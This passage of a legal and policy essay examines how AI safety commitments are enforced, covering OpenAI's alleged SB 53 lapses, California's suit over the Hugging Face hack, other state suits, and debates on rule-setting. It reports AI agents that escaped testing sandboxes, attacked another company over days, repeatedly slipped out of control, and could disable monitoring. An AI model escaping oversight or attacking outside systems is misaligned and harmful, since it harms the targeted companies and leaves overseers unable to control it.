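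In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of never doing this. By then, Forlini reports, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. None of the models' safety reports gives a tier for any of the four dangers. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times this year.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described its older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the older framework and had rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking.

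This answers part of the charge. Readers of the safety report for GPT-6 Astra learn that OpenAI considers the model extremely capable at hacking, and a tier number would add little. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The older ratings therefore can't replace the missing tier for that danger, which is the one that had embarrassed OpenAI in July.

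OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would only partly help its case, because when a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework and their results. In its reply, OpenAI also treats the newer framework as a description of what it does elsewhere, but the law requires a company to follow whatever it writes in its framework.

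The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February was about what an ambiguous sentence meant. This one is much simpler, since anyone can search a safety report for a tier. If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each missing tier as a separate violation, there would be twelve violations, four dangers for each of three releases, and OpenAI could have to pay up to $12 million.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face hack

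California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, two months after the Midas Project made its charge. His suit is about the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's assurances that it was testing its models safely. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, calls several of these assurances misleading:

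- OpenAI monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes, or closed environments, secure enough to stop them from getting out and doing damage.
- It ran experimental sessions under strict control and with constant oversight.
- It used appropriate safeguards throughout development.

The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing and failed to follow its internal policies. No court has tested these allegations, although OpenAI has confirmed that its agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

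Some of the assurances are easier to prove false than others. People can disagree about whether monitoring was "robust", and courts often dismiss such praise as too vague to deceive anyone. "Constant oversight" is closer to a statement of fact, and it will be hard to defend if nobody at OpenAI noticed for days that hundreds of agents were attacking another company.

The suit rests on two California laws that weren't written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The other claim, under public nuisance law, is that OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangers the community.

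The complaint doesn't mention SB 53 in its introduction or in its caption, which lists the laws behind the suit. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) also mentions only the nuisance and unfair-competition claims. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a company's violation of another law counts as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But SB 53 doesn't seem to be the main basis for the first big state case about how a developer tests its models, perhaps because the July hack fell outside the law's rules.

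The older Unfair Competition Law may also cost OpenAI more. Its penalties go up to only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication separately, so 400 of them could cost as much as one violation of SB 53. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2022 over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices. The complaint's title also lists civil penalties. Barmann mentions monetary damages, which would compensate victims rather than go to the state as penalties do.

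OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had found. He said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other developers' models have also broken into outside systems, which might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But that wouldn't rebut the deception claim if OpenAI told people that it was watching its agents constantly when it wasn't.

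The closest precedent for this part of the case is a 1998 lawsuit in which an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike under the same law over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the constitution protected the statements because they were part of a public debate. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that they could count as commercial speech, which gets less protection. Nike settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the statements were true. But the ruling means that California consumer law can cover what a company says about its own conduct, even if its products are exactly as advertised.

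The investigation has already produced information that trackers and reporters couldn't get. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure may include many trivial incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI has refused to give full details and has answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court can order the company to hand over more.

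When OpenAI reorganised as a more conventional business in October 2025, Bonta announced that his office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A company can't revise a promise to a regulator as freely as its own policy. But thirteen months later he accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, so a general assurance that safety comes first may be of little use even to the official who negotiated it.

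### Florida, other states and federal subpoenas

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised the chatbot as reliable and safe for teenagers while knowing it was dangerous. The state also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before California filed its case. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product.

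These suits are mostly about a product people can already use, so the states can gather evidence from customers, whereas California has to find out what happened inside a laboratory. In that respect Florida is more like the buyers who sued over Siri, although the alleged injuries are far worse.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive practices by either company without an AI-specific law. A subpoena is a demand for information, so it isn't an accusation that a company broke the law.

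The main legal routes differ in who can use them and in what they have to prove:

| Law | Who can sue | Must the company have meant to deceive? | What it can cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sherman Act, Section 2 | Government and competitors | It must have known the announcement was false | Three times a competitor's losses |
| Ordinary securities fraud | Regulators and investors | Yes, or it must have been reckless | Investors' losses, and penalties |
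| Securities Act, Section 11 | People who bought the offered shares | No | Losses up to the offering price |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public officials, and people who lost money or property | No | Court orders and repayment, plus up to $2,500 per violation in officials' suits |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | No, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation |

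### Do enforceable promises become thinner?

Companies can respond to a law like SB 53 by promising less. If a state can fine a developer for breaking a precise rule but not a vague one, the developer's lawyers will presumably recommend vague rules. The main example is Anthropic, which wrote a separate document for the law.

Anthropic had supported SB 53, and shortly before the law took effect it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time still contained detailed safeguards and the duty to pause, as a voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. California therefore couldn't enforce the detailed promises in the voluntary policy.

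However, the two documents have different purposes. When Anthropic published the newer one, it said its voluntary policy would describe what it thought best, even where this went beyond the law. That is reasonable, since a developer might stop writing down its ambitions if each became a legal duty on publication. But readers may mistake the voluntary policy for the binding document. Two months after publishing the newer document, Anthropic withdrew the general duty to pause from its voluntary policy, and SB 53 gave nobody the power to prevent this.

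OpenAI also has two documents, but its legal one, the Frontier Governance Framework, is broader in at least one respect. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's older policy doesn't assess loss of control at all. The law seems to have led OpenAI to make a broader promise, which it then allegedly failed to keep.

A company's lawyers who favor a thin framework probably worry less about the fines than about what would follow a violation. Customers and investors could cite the violation in their own suits, and the state could use it in a larger case under the Unfair Competition Law. Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter companies of this size, and that is surely right, since Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine that small shouldn't frighten lawyers into weakening a promise either, so fear of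 the fines can't fully explain thin frameworks.

Securities law offers better evidence that fear of being sued makes companies say less. Congress protected honest forecasts in 1995 partly because companies were keeping quiet to avoid lawsuits. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001), Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson compared high-technology firms before and after the change and found that more of them issued sales and earnings forecasts afterwards, and did so more often. Other things changed in those years, including a boom in technology shares, so the law may not explain all of the increase. Still, the objection that legal risk makes companies say less shouldn't be dismissed as an excuse.

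Warnings and research findings, like promises, can be used against the developers that publish them. The four advocacy groups that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX quote the developers' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence against them. California likewise cites OpenAI's reports that its agents could disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

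But a company can't escape every kind of liability by saying less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't say nothing. Its ban on misleading statements also covers what they say about catastrophic risk outside that framework. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have kept its voluntary policy, it could be breaking the law even though the policy isn't binding. California's nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything, so a developer with no safety policy could face the same claim if its agents attacked another company.

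When promises commit developers to little, liability for the danger itself therefore works better than a stricter duty to keep those promises. But liability is slow and usually comes after the harm, and a developer will release dozens of models in the time a long case can take. California counties and cities spent 19 years suing makers of lead paint for creating a public nuisance before settling for $305 million in 2019.

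### Who should write the rules and check them

If companies write weak rules for themselves, someone else could set a minimum. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, Gallagher reports. He thinks the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to know the best standards, and that technologists should lead.

Recent history supports Ball on the speed of change. Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge, for example, stopped being informative within a few years. If a legislature had written those tests into law in 2023, developers might still have to run them. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which benefits from flexible rules, but when he advised on a report about SB 53 he worked at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation.

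Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't think companies should either. She points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets". The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and private bodies licensed by the government would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Methods could then change without new legislation. The private bodies would need close supervision because a developer choosing between them might prefer the most lenient.

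In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer. It defends giving companies room to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise. In return, it argues, public bodies should check what companies say about risks and whether the practices work. It also presents SB 53 as partly a way to collect evidence for later laws, since acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed.

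That division of labour is sensible, but so far California has relied much more on trust than on verification. The writers themselves say the state needs to become better able to evaluate and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as something California has yet to decide. That decision matters because, as with the auditors promised under the White House accord, checks achieve little if the rules require almost nothing.

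A law could require more precision without choosing the tests. It could require each developer to name its own tests before training a model, set the result that would trigger safeguards, and publish that result with the model. The developer could change these rules for its next model, but not for one already in training. This would let technologists decide the content of the rules, as Ball wants, and would have prevented most of the arguments over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer could still set a very lenient threshold, so the law would probably also need to set a minimum for the worst dangers.

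Different promises also need different checks. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by reading public documents, and a state office could do the same in an afternoon. An inspector would have to see OpenAI's logs and interview its staff to find out whether it monitored its agents. California's attorney general has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). A few specialists could investigate an accident, but they could hardly inspect every developer before every release.

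New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid such duties by moving. But according to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress overrode them, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again, and much would depend on whether states could still use their ordinary laws against deception.
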